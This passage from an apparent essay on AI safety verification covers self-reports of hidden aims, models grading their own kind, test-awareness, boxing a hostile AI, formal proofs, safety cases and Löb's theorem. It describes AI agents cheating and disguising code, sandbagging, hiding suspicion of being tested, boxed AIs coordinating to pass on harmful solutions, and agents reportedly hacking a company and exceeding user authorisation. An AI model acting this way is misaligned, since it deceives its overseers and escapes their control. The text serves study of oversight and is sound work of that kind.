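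Li and colleagues then trained the model on 770 short examples about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted this when asked, and in the other half it gave a right answer and confirmed it. None of the examples involved a hidden aim, but the trained model still admitted its hidden aims in the long tasks, with an F1 score of 0.98. This score combines the share of hidden aims that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true, and is 1 if both are perfect. The model falsely claimed a hidden aim in at most 1% of the trials without one, so it must have admitted roughly 96% or 97% of its hidden aims.

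A denial from this model was about 30 times as probable if it had no hidden aim as if it had one. That ratio is far higher than any of the invented grid systems achieved, but below the 43 that the engineers needed when a mistake would be catastrophic. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the aim, depending on the task. Asking the model whether it had hidden goals worked better than asking whether it was causing harm.

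The experiment tests reporting, since the hidden aim was written in the model's instructions and the model only had to repeat it. Li and colleagues note that the model reported what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded. The grid system's disregard for hospitals is not written anywhere, so a system with this training might answer every question honestly and still not mention it. If an operator had secretly instructed the system to favour one factory, the same training could well lead it to reveal that instruction.

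### Models that grade their own kind

Developers and researchers also use models to judge models, and the judge often evaluates its own answers too. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide which answers from Claude models, including its own, showed awareness of an injected concept. In the study of cheating agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 judged the transcripts, including some from GPT-5.6 Sol itself. A finding counted only when both judges agreed.

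The two judges agreed well, scoring 0.80 on whether an agent had recognised the conflict and 0.93 on whether it had disguised its code, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Requiring both to agree protects against a judge that reports nonexistent faults, but not against a lenient one, because either judge can keep a fault out of the count by missing it. If GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own transcripts leniently, as the experiments on self-attribution bias suggest it might have, the true share of episodes in which it knew and did not disclose would be higher than 31%.

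This grading doesn't require introspection. A judge reading a transcript has the same evidence as anyone else who reads it, and a person can check a sample of its verdicts. Anthropic could likewise check Mythos Preview's criticisms of the Opus 4.7 alignment draft without trusting that Mythos Preview had access to its own internals or those of Opus 4.7. Developers have much less reason to trust a model's answers about tendencies that no transcript records.

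### When a model may know that it is being tested

All these figures come from tests, and a model that detects a test may report differently in real use. Suppose an unsafe model reports its fault in 95% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 60% of the others. If it classifies 80% of tests correctly, developers will measure a reporting rate of 88%. If it misclassifies only 10% of real conversations as tests, the rate in use will be about 64%. If a safe model answers "yes" 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 7.9 in tests but only 2.6 in use.

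*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* reports that in 35% of cheating episodes, the agents considered in their reasoning whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. They cheated anyway, so thinking about a possible check doesn't guarantee good conduct.

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when the company suppressed the internal signs that it had recognised a test. This makes it harder to compare models' predictions about themselves with their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they could not detect test-awareness, and several of the leading models hardly misbehaved in their simulated workplaces. If those models behaved well because they had recognised a test, a model that predicted some misconduct might be right about its conduct in real use and still score poorly.

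There is less evidence about self-reports. Qwen3-8B became slightly more honest when abhishuoza told it that it would have to confess and that both its answer and confession would be evaluated. But its training had rewarded honest confessions, so it had no incentive to be less honest when told to expect one. The finding is weak evidence about how a more capable model would behave if its goal were to pass the evaluation.

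Developers can't tell whether a model suspects it is being tested just by searching its reasoning for mentions of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the right answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their written reasoning. They could similarly omit a suspicion that they were being tested.

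Better self-knowledge could make the problem worse. Bozoukov and colleagues warn that a model that can recognize its own abilities may be better able to underperform on purpose, and Lindsey raises a similar concern about deception. A grid system that could identify its faults exactly, but had not learned to report them, would be able to tell which questions to be careful with.

A more direct check would apply Anthropic's method to the self-report. The engineers could ask the grid system whether it has ever cut power to a hospital to keep a factory running, first normally and then with the internal signs of test-awareness suppressed. If it reports more with those signs suppressed, its ordinary answers are unreliable. If the answers match, the engineers have learned less, because the suppression may have missed some of the signs, or the system may be unable to detect the fault either way.

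## Proving safety from the design instead of asking the system

The grid system can't report a fault it can't detect, however honest it becomes. A proof about its design would avoid both this problem and concealment, but the engineers would still have to trust the proof's definition of safety and the program that checks the proof.

### An untrusted maker and a trusted checker

Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes letting a hostile AI build the system that people would eventually run. Suppose people have a powerful AI they can't trust, called Hal, and an exact definition of a class of programs that a computer can verify to be friendly. They give Hal whatever information it asks for and run it for a few hours, during which it can hand over the code of one AI. Hal runs under an encryption method that lets a computer run a program without decrypting its data, which keeps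 Hal from affecting the outside world. People then destroy Hal, and a simple checking program tests the code. If the code passes, the new AI runs and may send one message out. If it fails, people learn only that Hal gave them nothing acceptable.

Hal can attach a certificate, which is a proof that a simple program can check line by line, so the arbiter doesn't have to work out for itself whether the new AI is friendly. For example, finding that 8,051 is divisible by 83 takes 23 divisions if you try the prime numbers in turn, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The multiplication is just as convincing if a liar supplied the factors or somebody guessed them.

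A certificate can therefore be much better evidence than a system's own "yes". Suppose that a safe grid system comes with a valid certificate 40% of the time, since many safe systems are too complicated for anyone to prove safe. Suppose also that the checker or the definition of safety has a 5% chance of containing a hole, and that the maker of an unsafe system will exploit any hole. The likelihood ratio of an accepted certificate is then 0.4/0.05 = 8, which raises the engineers' probability that the system is safe from 0.7 to 0.95. If they reduce the chance of a hole to 0.5%, the ratio is 80, above the 43 they needed when a mistake would be catastrophic. With a 5% chance of a hole, a rejection lowers the probability only to 0.60, because most rejected systems are safe ones that nobody could prove safe.

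Discussing Hal, one commenter pointed out that even a small hole matters because a hostile maker would search for it, though an honest one would rarely stumble on it. Another added that wrongly rejecting a good AI does far less harm.

Others asked why the arbiter would withstand an AI that could talk a person into anything. Christiano answered that the arbiter only processes a string of agreed length, and that programmers can already prove how sufficiently simple programs will behave. He advised against using any arbiter too powerful to verify. Somebody suggested combining two arbiters, each with a 50% chance of an exploitable hole, to reduce the risk to 25%. Another commenter doubted that anyone could know the holes were independent.

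The scheme is meant to protect people from a bad successor but can't guarantee a good one, since Hal may also hand over nothing. Hal can't stall by showing people impressive prototypes, because nobody sees its work, but a commenter noted that handing over nothing might still serve its aims if people responded by running a similar AI with more resources.

### The dispute with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky wanted proofs for a different purpose. He was considering an AI that relatively trusted people build, that starts out fairly simple, and that then rewrites itself perhaps a billion times. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's aims, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a billion rewrites. Ordinary testing could not show that the risk was that low, so he wanted the AI to prove certain things before each rewrite. Löb's theorem makes this difficult because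 it limits what a system can prove about its own proofs.

Such proofs preserve the programmers' good intentions as the AI is built, so those intentions have to be there at the start. A finished AI from a hostile superintelligence has no good intentions to preserve. Yudkowsky expected verifying it to require considerably stronger techniques. He thought it very unlikely that people would ever have those techniques and be able to build a hostile superintelligence, yet be unable to build a friendly AI directly. A commenter who agreed compared the idea to a space suit for horses, which nobody needed because people who could reach the moon could also build an electric rover.

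Christiano replied that people were also very unlikely to be able to build a friendly AI before a hostile one. He allowed that both of them could be right, in which case people would be in trouble. He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. People would need only a formal language for stating what friendliness is. When another commenter assumed that Yudkowsky accepted this about proofs of friendliness, Yudkowsky answered that it was false, but he found the explanation too long for the thread.

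Christiano is right that a computer can check each step of a fully written-out proof, however clever the prover was. But he conceded that describing friendliness formally might be as hard as the original problem. Hal can't be trusted to write that description, because it would write one that its own successor meets.

Another of his arguments starts from Yudkowsky's own project. If Yudkowsky's theory could show that certain changes to a program preserve friendliness, Hal could look for a series of such changes leading from a program already known to be friendly to a new one. An arbiter would check each change and accept the new program if they all qualified. This would work only if people supplied the friendly starting program themselves, so Hal could save them the labour of improving a friendly AI but not of making the first one.

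### What a valid proof still assumes

The first thing that can be wrong is the specification, the exact statement of what the proof establishes. A commenter under Christiano's post wrote, "The problem isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms." Suppose the engineers specify that the grid system must never disconnect a hospital. The system could meet this requirement and still supply a hospital at too low a voltage for its equipment. If they add a minimum voltage, the system could keep the hospital fully supplied but cut off the pumping station that provides its water. Engineers can only correct the gaps that somebody has thought of, so others may remain.

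These gaps are much more dangerous when the maker is hostile. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano pointed out that a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. Suppose a million designs for the grid system meet the specification, and ten of them would do serious harm in a way the specification doesn't cover. A maker who picked a design at random would deliver a harmful one once in 100,000 times, while a hostile maker would deliver one every time. Proving that a design meets the specification means we no longer have to rely on the maker's honesty and knowledge for the specified property, but we rely on them as much as before for everything else.

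Christiano tried to prevent an AI from choosing which solution people receive. People would ask a series of boxed AIs only yes-or-no questions, beginning with whether there is a solution of a given length. They would then ask whether it starts with 0, and so on, until they had spelled out the shortest solution, or the alphabetically first one if several were equally short. They would release each AI that found what they asked for and destroy the others. A faster version would need about 80 questions for a solution a trillion digits long. Christiano later added that the scheme doesn't work at all, after commenters argued that the AIs might coordinate without communicating. Some could accept destruction and hide the harmless solutions so that people ended up with a harmful one. He also wrote that he did not think boxing an AI was a good idea, but that it deserved study because people may have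 little control over when a hostile AI becomes possible.

A proof also needs a model of the world. For the grid, this would include how much current each line can carry and how the load shifts when a switch opens. If the model comes from last spring's plans and a utility has since rewired a substation, the proof is still correct for the old grid, but it doesn't show that the hospitals will keep their power on the current one.

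Unlike a single best guess, a proof can cover every possibility the engineers list. If any of ten substations may have been rewired in a known way, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible grids, and the engineers can ask for a proof that the hospitals keep their power on all of them. Such a proof holds even if nobody can observe which grid is the real one. This test makes the system more cautious, because an order that is safe on only 1,023 of the grids fails, and it gives no protection against a change that nobody listed.

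Finally, the machine has to run the program that the proof describes. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may introduce an error, a technician may install an older version, or a memory chip may fail. If the grid system keeps learning after the engineers connect it, it will soon be a different program, so the proof must also cover the learning. Engineers can confirm that a file is unchanged by comparing its short digital fingerprint with the original's, and cryptographers have devised proofs that a given output came from a given model. The physical machine is harder to verify. Even in Christiano's box, the computer could give off radiation that leaked the secret key, although the encryption was mathematically sound.

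Suppose the engineers are 95% sure of the specification, 90% sure of the model of the grid and 98% sure that the machine runs the right program. If these judgments are independent, the proof applies to the real system with probability 0.84. The system may be safe even if one of the assumptions fails, but the proof doesn't show it. To be 99% sure that the proof applies, they would need to be about 99.7% sure of each assumption.

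### Rice's theorem and programs built for proof

A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 seems to rule out proving safety from a system's design. It concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property.

If a judge program could always determine whether a program would ever cut off a hospital, it could also be used to determine whether any given program P ever finishes. We could write a new program that runs P without access to the grid, then cuts off a hospital if P finishes. The judge would classify the new program as harmful exactly when P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so the judge cannot exist.

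Real computers have limited memory, so a judge could in principle try every state. This is impractical because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

However, the theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for all programs. Christiano's arbiter avoids this limit by accepting programs that come with a valid proof and rejecting all others, including many that are safe. Designers can also choose to write programs they can prove things about.

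In the chess program from the 2008 debate, for example, one part lists the legal moves in the current position, a second part ranks them, and the last step plays the highest-ranked move on the list. To prove that the program makes only legal moves, a programmer needs to examine just the part that makes the list and the step that picks from it. The proof would be the same even if the ranking came from a neural network that nobody understands.

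Unknown, the commenter who doubted that anyone could prove such things about an AI, objected that an intelligent player could cheat when nobody was looking, as a person could. He also thought that a rigid limit on a program's outputs showed that it was not intelligent. This second claim doesn't hold for the chess program, because its design limits which moves it can play, not how well it chooses among them. The objection about cheating is stronger. A proof that all the program's moves are legal doesn't show that it will leave its opponent's clock alone, so the programmer needs a second proof that it has no access to the clock.

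The grid engineers could use the same structure. The system would propose switching orders, and a small gate program would pass on only those that keep every hospital supplied. The engineers would have to prove the gate correct and show that no order can reach the switches without going through it. This would protect the hospitals even if the system proposed orders that would cut off their power, although the gate would still depend on a correct specification and accurate readings from the switches.

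### Models that prove each answer

A neural network can also learn to supply proofs. This idea builds on interactive proofs, in which a prover answers questions from a verifier. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives the standard definition, which has two conditions. Completeness means that the verifier almost always accepts a true claim if both sides follow the rules. Soundness means that the verifier almost always rejects a false claim, whatever the prover does. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the verifier must work quickly.

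Suppose a colour-blind engineer holds two cables that look identical to her, and the grid system reports that they differ in colour. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the cables are the same colour, the system can only guess, and its chance of being right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers would therefore confirm a difference that she can't see. Repetition works here, although it did nothing for a biased self-assessment, because her coin tosses are independent of any fault in the system.

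*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to trained models. Developers usually measure a model's accuracy as an average over many inputs, which guarantees nothing about any particular one. If the grid system issues 200 orders a day and 99.9% are correct, it will issue a wrong one about every five days on average, and developers can't tell which from the accuracy figure. A self-proving model gives an answer and must then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. It succeeds on most inputs. The verifier's soundness means that, on every input, it has only a small chance of accepting a wrong answer, whichever model gives it.

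Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and prove its answer. The proof can be short. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21, and a verifier can confirm it by checking that 21 divides both numbers and that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left-hand side, so it can't be larger than 21. No such proof exists for a wrong answer. For example, 7 divides both numbers, but no multiples of 1,071 and 462 combine to give 7, and 42 doesn't divide 1,071.

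Self-proving models would need a good deal more before they could be used for safety. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that they rely on verifiers written by hand. For arithmetic, the verifier can use an established definition of a correct answer, but for the grid it would again need the specification, including the hospitals and pumping stations. A self-proving model also proves one answer at a time, and a correct "yes" to "Am I safe?" covers everything the system will ever do, so the engineers would do better to demand a proof for each switching order.

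They would then need a rule for orders that arrive without a proof. If the system can supply proofs for 96% of its 200 daily orders, eight a day will lack one, and not carrying those out may be dangerous in a storm. The verifier also has to keep track of earlier orders, because two orders that are harmless separately can black out a hospital when combined.

A system could be good at running the grid and poor at explaining itself to a verifier. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using one model to solve the problem and a second to turn the solution into a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. The paper distinguishes being checkable from being correct, since a model may get some problems wrong and still give sound, checkable proofs for those it gets right. The engineers could then keep their best planner and train another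 model to write its proofs.

The guarantee is weaker when a person does the checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, whereas a person may make mistakes. If there is a 1% chance that the engineer with the cables has misunderstood the test and will accept any reply, her risk of accepting a false claim cannot fall below 1%, however many rounds she plays.

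### Neural networks and "guaranteed safe" AI

Engineers have long checked circuits and conventional programs with model checkers, which search the possible states of a design for one that violates a requirement. A model checker is itself a large program and may contain errors. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker that uses interactive proofs to certify its results. This is the same division between an untrusted prover and a simple verifier that Christiano wanted for AIs.

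Proofs about neural networks are harder to get. A common method starts with a range of possible inputs and calculates the range of values that each unit in the network could produce. If the range for the final output contains no forbidden values, the engineers have a proof for every input in the starting range. But the calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose two units both pass on the same sensor reading, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gives −1 to 1. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the method can't prove things that are true.

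Exact methods avoid this by treating the cases where a unit is active separately from those where it is inactive. With 50 units that could each be active or inactive, there may be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a thousand trillion, and large language models have millions of units. Engineers can also look for structure inside the network that shortens the proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* reports that Gross and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees this way in 2024, but that their approach did not yet scale to the larger models and problems in the paper's own experiments.

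*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the most ambitious plan for proof, a family of approaches called "guaranteed safe" AI. Each approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic. For example, the engineers might ask for a proof that the chance of any hospital losing power for more than a minute is below one in a million per year.

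Dalrymple and colleagues compare advanced AI with critical infrastructure, which has to meet high safety standards. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. They also argue that their approaches could plausibly meet this standard while remaining competitive with AI that has no safety guarantees.

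The strongest objection is that a proof would give false confidence if its world model described people poorly. Physicists have equations for how current flows through a grid, but nobody has equations for how a lonely person will respond to months of conversation with a chatbot. Supporters can reply that the model could allow for many possible responses, much as the grid proof covers 1,024 grids. But a model of people broad enough to be right might allow for so many responses that nothing useful could be proved from it. The plan is therefore much more convincing for a system with a narrow task and well-understood surroundings, such as the grid gate, than for a general assistant.

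Leading developers have not reached this standard. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm while it is still developing a model. It relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a model can reach. Some parts of a sandbox may be simple enough for formal proof, but OpenAI emphasises tests in which teams of its strongest models try to break out and reach the internet.

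### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A safety case for the grid system might start with the claim that connecting it will not endanger hospitals, and divide this into three smaller claims that the gate blocks harmful orders, that operators notice when it fails, and that they can disconnect the system within a minute. The engineers might support the first of these with a proof, the second with tests and the third with drills.

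A safety case can allow for uncertainty in a way that a single proof can't. If the gate lets through one harmful order in 100, and the operators miss one in 20 of those, one harmful order in 2,000 does damage. This assumes that the failures are independent. If the gate and the operators use the same map of the switches, and there is a one-in-200 chance that the map has an error that defeats both, the risk rises to about one in 180. A reader of the safety case can look for such dependence and ask for separate evidence. No program can check the whole argument, so its strength depends on the judgment of the people who write and review it. Feakins and colleagues found significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have used safety cases so far.

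OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on 29 September 2026, after its AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for what it does, and not the model's later use. They call for better alignment training, stronger containment and closer monitoring. For example, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, store records of its actions where nobody can alter them, and automatically pause a run when a monitor detects danger.

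OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would be far ahead of current practice. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and it required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It had also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests was not always honest about its actions and exceeded what users had authorised.

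These decisions put some of the burden on the developer, as Dalrymple and colleagues wanted. OpenAI went further on 30 November, when it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Such a demonstration would still be an argument from evidence, because it could show that monitors caught the misconduct in the tests but not that they will catch every kind of misconduct.

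Outsiders can test the evidence. In October, Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI had restarted training with additional safeguards, and that the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. One false premise removes the guarantee of a formal proof, but a safety case can survive one if its other claims are strong enough without it and its authors revise the case rather than just fixing the flaw and keeping the conclusion.

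## Why a system cannot vouch for itself

### The driver and her fuel gauge

A safety case would lose much of its force if all its evidence came from the system it was about. Philosophers have studied this difficulty in a much simpler instrument. Jonathan Vogel (2000) described a driver, Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is accurate, although she has no reason to believe that it is. As the philosopher Barnett sets out the case, she cannot see into the tank, does not remember whether she filled it recently, and has no other source of information about it. She decides to test the gauge by reading it:

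1. The gauge reads "full" today. (She sees this.)
2. The tank is full today. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. The gauge is therefore right today.
4. The gauge was right on ten days out of ten. (She repeats steps 1 to 3 each day.)
5. The gauge is therefore reliable.

Each step looks acceptable. Her eyesight is good, and drivers normally believe their gauges without testing them first. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and step 5 is an ordinary generalisation from a good record. But she has learned nothing about the gauge, because both things she compares in step 3 come from it, and a gauge stuck at "full" would also have scored ten out of ten.

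The probability of a perfect score is 1 whether or not the gauge works, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for Nesov's coin. Checking the gauge against a dipstick would change the ratio. If a working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time and a broken one 20% of the time, three agreements multiply the odds that the gauge works by 4.75³, or about 107, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.99.

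The grid system could make Roxanne's mistake with its own record. If it judges again whether each of a thousand past orders was harmful, every new judgment may match the original. That would show that its standard has not changed, but the standard may still leave out hospitals.

### Whether a circular argument can justify trust

William Alston (1986) called an argument epistemically circular if it concludes that a source is reliable but we can get its premises only by relying on that source. This can happen even when the conclusion is not among the premises. People face this problem when they check their own faculties. For example, someone who checks their eyesight by reading a printed test result relies on their eyesight to read it.

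Alston concluded that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if the source is in fact reliable, because its premises are then justified too. He also saw that a crystal-ball gazer can argue in the same way and reach the same favourable conclusion. The argument therefore can't help the engineers, who don't yet know whether the source is more like good eyesight or a crystal ball.

Alston's view fits well with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In *Bootstrap and rollback*, Kallestrup defines "basic knowledge" as knowledge that someone gains from a reliable process without first knowing that the process is reliable. A reliabilist can say that Roxanne has basic knowledge that her tank is full. But generalising from a good record is also a reliable process, so the reliabilist seems forced to accept step 5.

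Stewart Cohen (2002) objected that this makes knowledge too easy to get. In one of his examples, which resembles Das's red wall, somebody who believes that a red-looking table is red can validly infer that it is not a white table under red light, without having checked the light. But if there is no basic knowledge, people have to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, and it is hard to see how they could find that out.

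*Reliabilism, bootstrapping, and epistemic circularity* (2013) distinguishes two defences of reliabilism. A reliabilist can accept the circular reasoning and argue that it is less bad than it looks, or agree that it is bad and deny that reliabilism permits it. Kallestrup finds recent attempts at the first defence unsuccessful. The second seems more promising, because Roxanne's routine approves every gauge it is applied to, so the routine as a whole is not a reliable way to sort good gauges from bad ones.

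Barnett thinks the problem is wider than circularity. In his view, it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about anything, not just about its own reliability. If he is right, the engineers need an independent check on any system they have reason to doubt before they rely on what it reports about candidate 7, the weather or the state of a substation.

### What internal checks can find

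Roxanne could detect some faults from the gauge alone. If the needle rises during a long drive without a stop for fuel, at least one reading is wrong. Internal checks like this can reveal a fault because accurate readings have to be consistent with each other.

Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a substation and leave on two lines, 60 on one and 40 on the other, with negligible losses. If the meter on the 60-megawatt line reads 10% too high, the outgoing total will be 66 + 40 = 106 against 100 coming in, and the grid system can detect the fault without outside help. If all three meters read 10% too high, they will show 110 coming in and 66 + 44 = 110 going out. The totals match, so the system cannot detect the fault from these readings alone.

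A failed consistency check is much stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose an accurate system passes the check 98% of the time and a faulty one passes 70% of the time. If the probability that the system is accurate starts at 0.7, a pass raises it only to 0.77, while a failure lowers it to 0.13. If a shared fault distorts every answer in the same direction, the faulty system passes as often as the accurate one, so a pass is no evidence of accuracy.

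### Testing an evaluator without known answers

An outside test normally needs correct answers to compare with the evaluator's. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) proposes the No-Data Algorithm, a test that needs no correct answers. It applies to yes-or-no labels and assumes that each label follows from a rubric (a list of criteria) and a rule for combining the results, such as a majority vote. The evaluator and a separate verifier both have the rubric, and the evaluator also claims to know the combining rule.

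For each case, the evaluator has to produce a second case that it claims is similar, together with a label for it. Once it has committed itself, the verifier picks one of two challenges at random:

- Structure: does every relevant part of the original case have a counterpart in the new one that gives the same results on all the criteria, including the components of any compound criterion?
- Result: does the new case as a whole give the same results on the rubric as the original?

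De Wynter argues that an evaluator without the knowledge it claims can prepare for only one of the two challenges. The paper puts the evaluator's chance of passing each round at 1/4, so its chance of passing r rounds is (1/4)ʳ, which is 1 in 64 for three rounds and about one in a million for ten.

The figure of 1/4 looks too low. If a cheat can always prepare for one challenge, and the verifier picks that challenge half the time, the cheat has a 1/2 chance of surviving each round, as in the test with the two cables. The bound would then be (1/2)ʳ, or 1 in 8 after three rounds, and reducing the risk to one in a million would take about twenty rounds instead of ten. The test would still work against this kind of cheat.

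De Wynter tried the method with three rounds per case on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the evaluators judged 498 strings of zeros and ones on criteria such as whether a string contains an even number of ones. The evaluators were OpenAI's o3-mini and a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases through a series of questions. In the second, GPT-4.1 judged a chatbot's answers in West Frisian, a language with about half a million speakers.

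| Evaluator and rubric | Correct labels | Cases in which it passed the challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, familiar rubric | 62.2% | 100% |
| Decision tree, unfamiliar rubric | 54.2% | 4.8% |
| o3-mini, familiar rubric | 99.8% | 81.3% |
| o3-mini, unfamiliar rubric | 60.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1, familiar rubric | 76.3% | about 87% |
| GPT-4.1, unfamiliar rubric | 51.5% | about 1% |

The pass rates clearly separate evaluators that knew the rubric from those that only claimed to, but they are a poor guide to accuracy. The decision tree passed every challenge on its familiar rubric but got more than a third of the labels wrong. De Wynter takes a high pass rate with low accuracy as a sign that an evaluator is uninformed, but someone without the correct labels can see only the pass rate and cannot measure accuracy.

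A consistently biased evaluator can pass for the same reason. Suppose the rubric asks whether the lines stayed within their limits, whether the factories kept their power and whether the hospitals kept theirs, and a day counts as safe only if all three answers are "yes". A biased evaluator works out all three answers correctly but ignores the one about hospitals when it gives its label. If only a hospital lost power one day, the evaluator can produce a similar day with the same three answers and label both days "safe". Both challenges compare the answers on the criteria but never check the label against the truth, so the evaluator passes every round. The bound does not apply to it, because it isn't bluffing about the criteria. The engineers could catch it by combining the three answers into a label themselves, but if they can do that, they hardly need the evaluator.

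De Wynter's formula for the accuracy of the final labels excludes this case because it assumes that an evaluator lies on exactly the items it labels wrongly. De Wynter also warns that the results are only as good as the rubric, which can have the same gaps as a specification. In the West Frisian experiment, GPT-4.1 played both roles, though with different prompts, so a fault in the model could have affected both.

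### What a formal system can prove about itself

Roxanne's argument generalises from a record. To avoid her problem, a system could try to prove that its reasoning is sound, but two theorems of mathematical logic limit such proofs.

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. An example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. "T ⊢ P" means T proves the sentence P. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that T can express facts about its own proofs. □P is the sentence in T that expresses "T proves P".

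Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If T is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then

T ⊬ Con(T), where Con(T) is ¬□(0 ≠ 0)

*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) defines the consistency statement of a formal system T, which expresses within T that T is consistent. If T is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer can list, it cannot prove this statement. An inconsistent system can, because a contradiction allows it to prove anything. If engineers found a proof in such a T that T is consistent, they would know that T is inconsistent. A consistent system can also wrongly prove that it is inconsistent. If T is consistent, adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent" produces another consistent system that proves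 its own inconsistency.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states it for any sentence P:

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P

The sentence □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". In other words, a proof of P in T would be reliable. T can prove □P → P only if it already proves P.

Löb's proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for any sentences P and Q:

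- D1: if T ⊢ P, then T ⊢ □P.
- D2: T ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- D3: T ⊢ □P → □□P.

D1 holds because T can check any finished proof. D2 holds because T can join a proof of P to a proof of P → Q to get a proof of Q. D3 means that T itself proves that if P is provable, so is □P. The argument also needs a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P". Gödel's coding method guarantees such a sentence, so T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P). Now assume that T ⊢ □P → P. Each line below is a theorem of T.

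| Step | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | Definition of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Step 1 and D1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | Step 2 and D2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Step 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 6 | □L → □P | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → P | Step 6 and the assumption |
| 8 | L | Step 7 and the definition of L |
| 9 | □L | Step 8 and D1 |
| 10 | P | Steps 7 and 9 |

The assumption is used only at step 7, where T infers P from "P is provable". Gödel's theorem is the case where P is the false sentence 0 ≠ 0. Con(T) is then equivalent to □P → P, so if T proved Con(T), it would also prove 0 ≠ 0.

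Löb's theorem can also lead a system to give a safety verdict without considering safety. Suppose the engineers program the grid system to print "yes" if it finds a proof in T that it will print "yes". T can prove that if such a proof exists, the system will find it and print "yes". This has the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem, T proves that the system will print "yes". The system then finds this proof and prints "yes".

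By Löb's theorem, two judges will approve each other if each approves on finding a proof that the other will approve. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for agents with limited resources, so the judges still approve each other when the length of proofs is capped, provided the cap is large enough. The same logic can be useful because it lets two programs that can read each other's code cooperate without either going first.

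### Approving a successor

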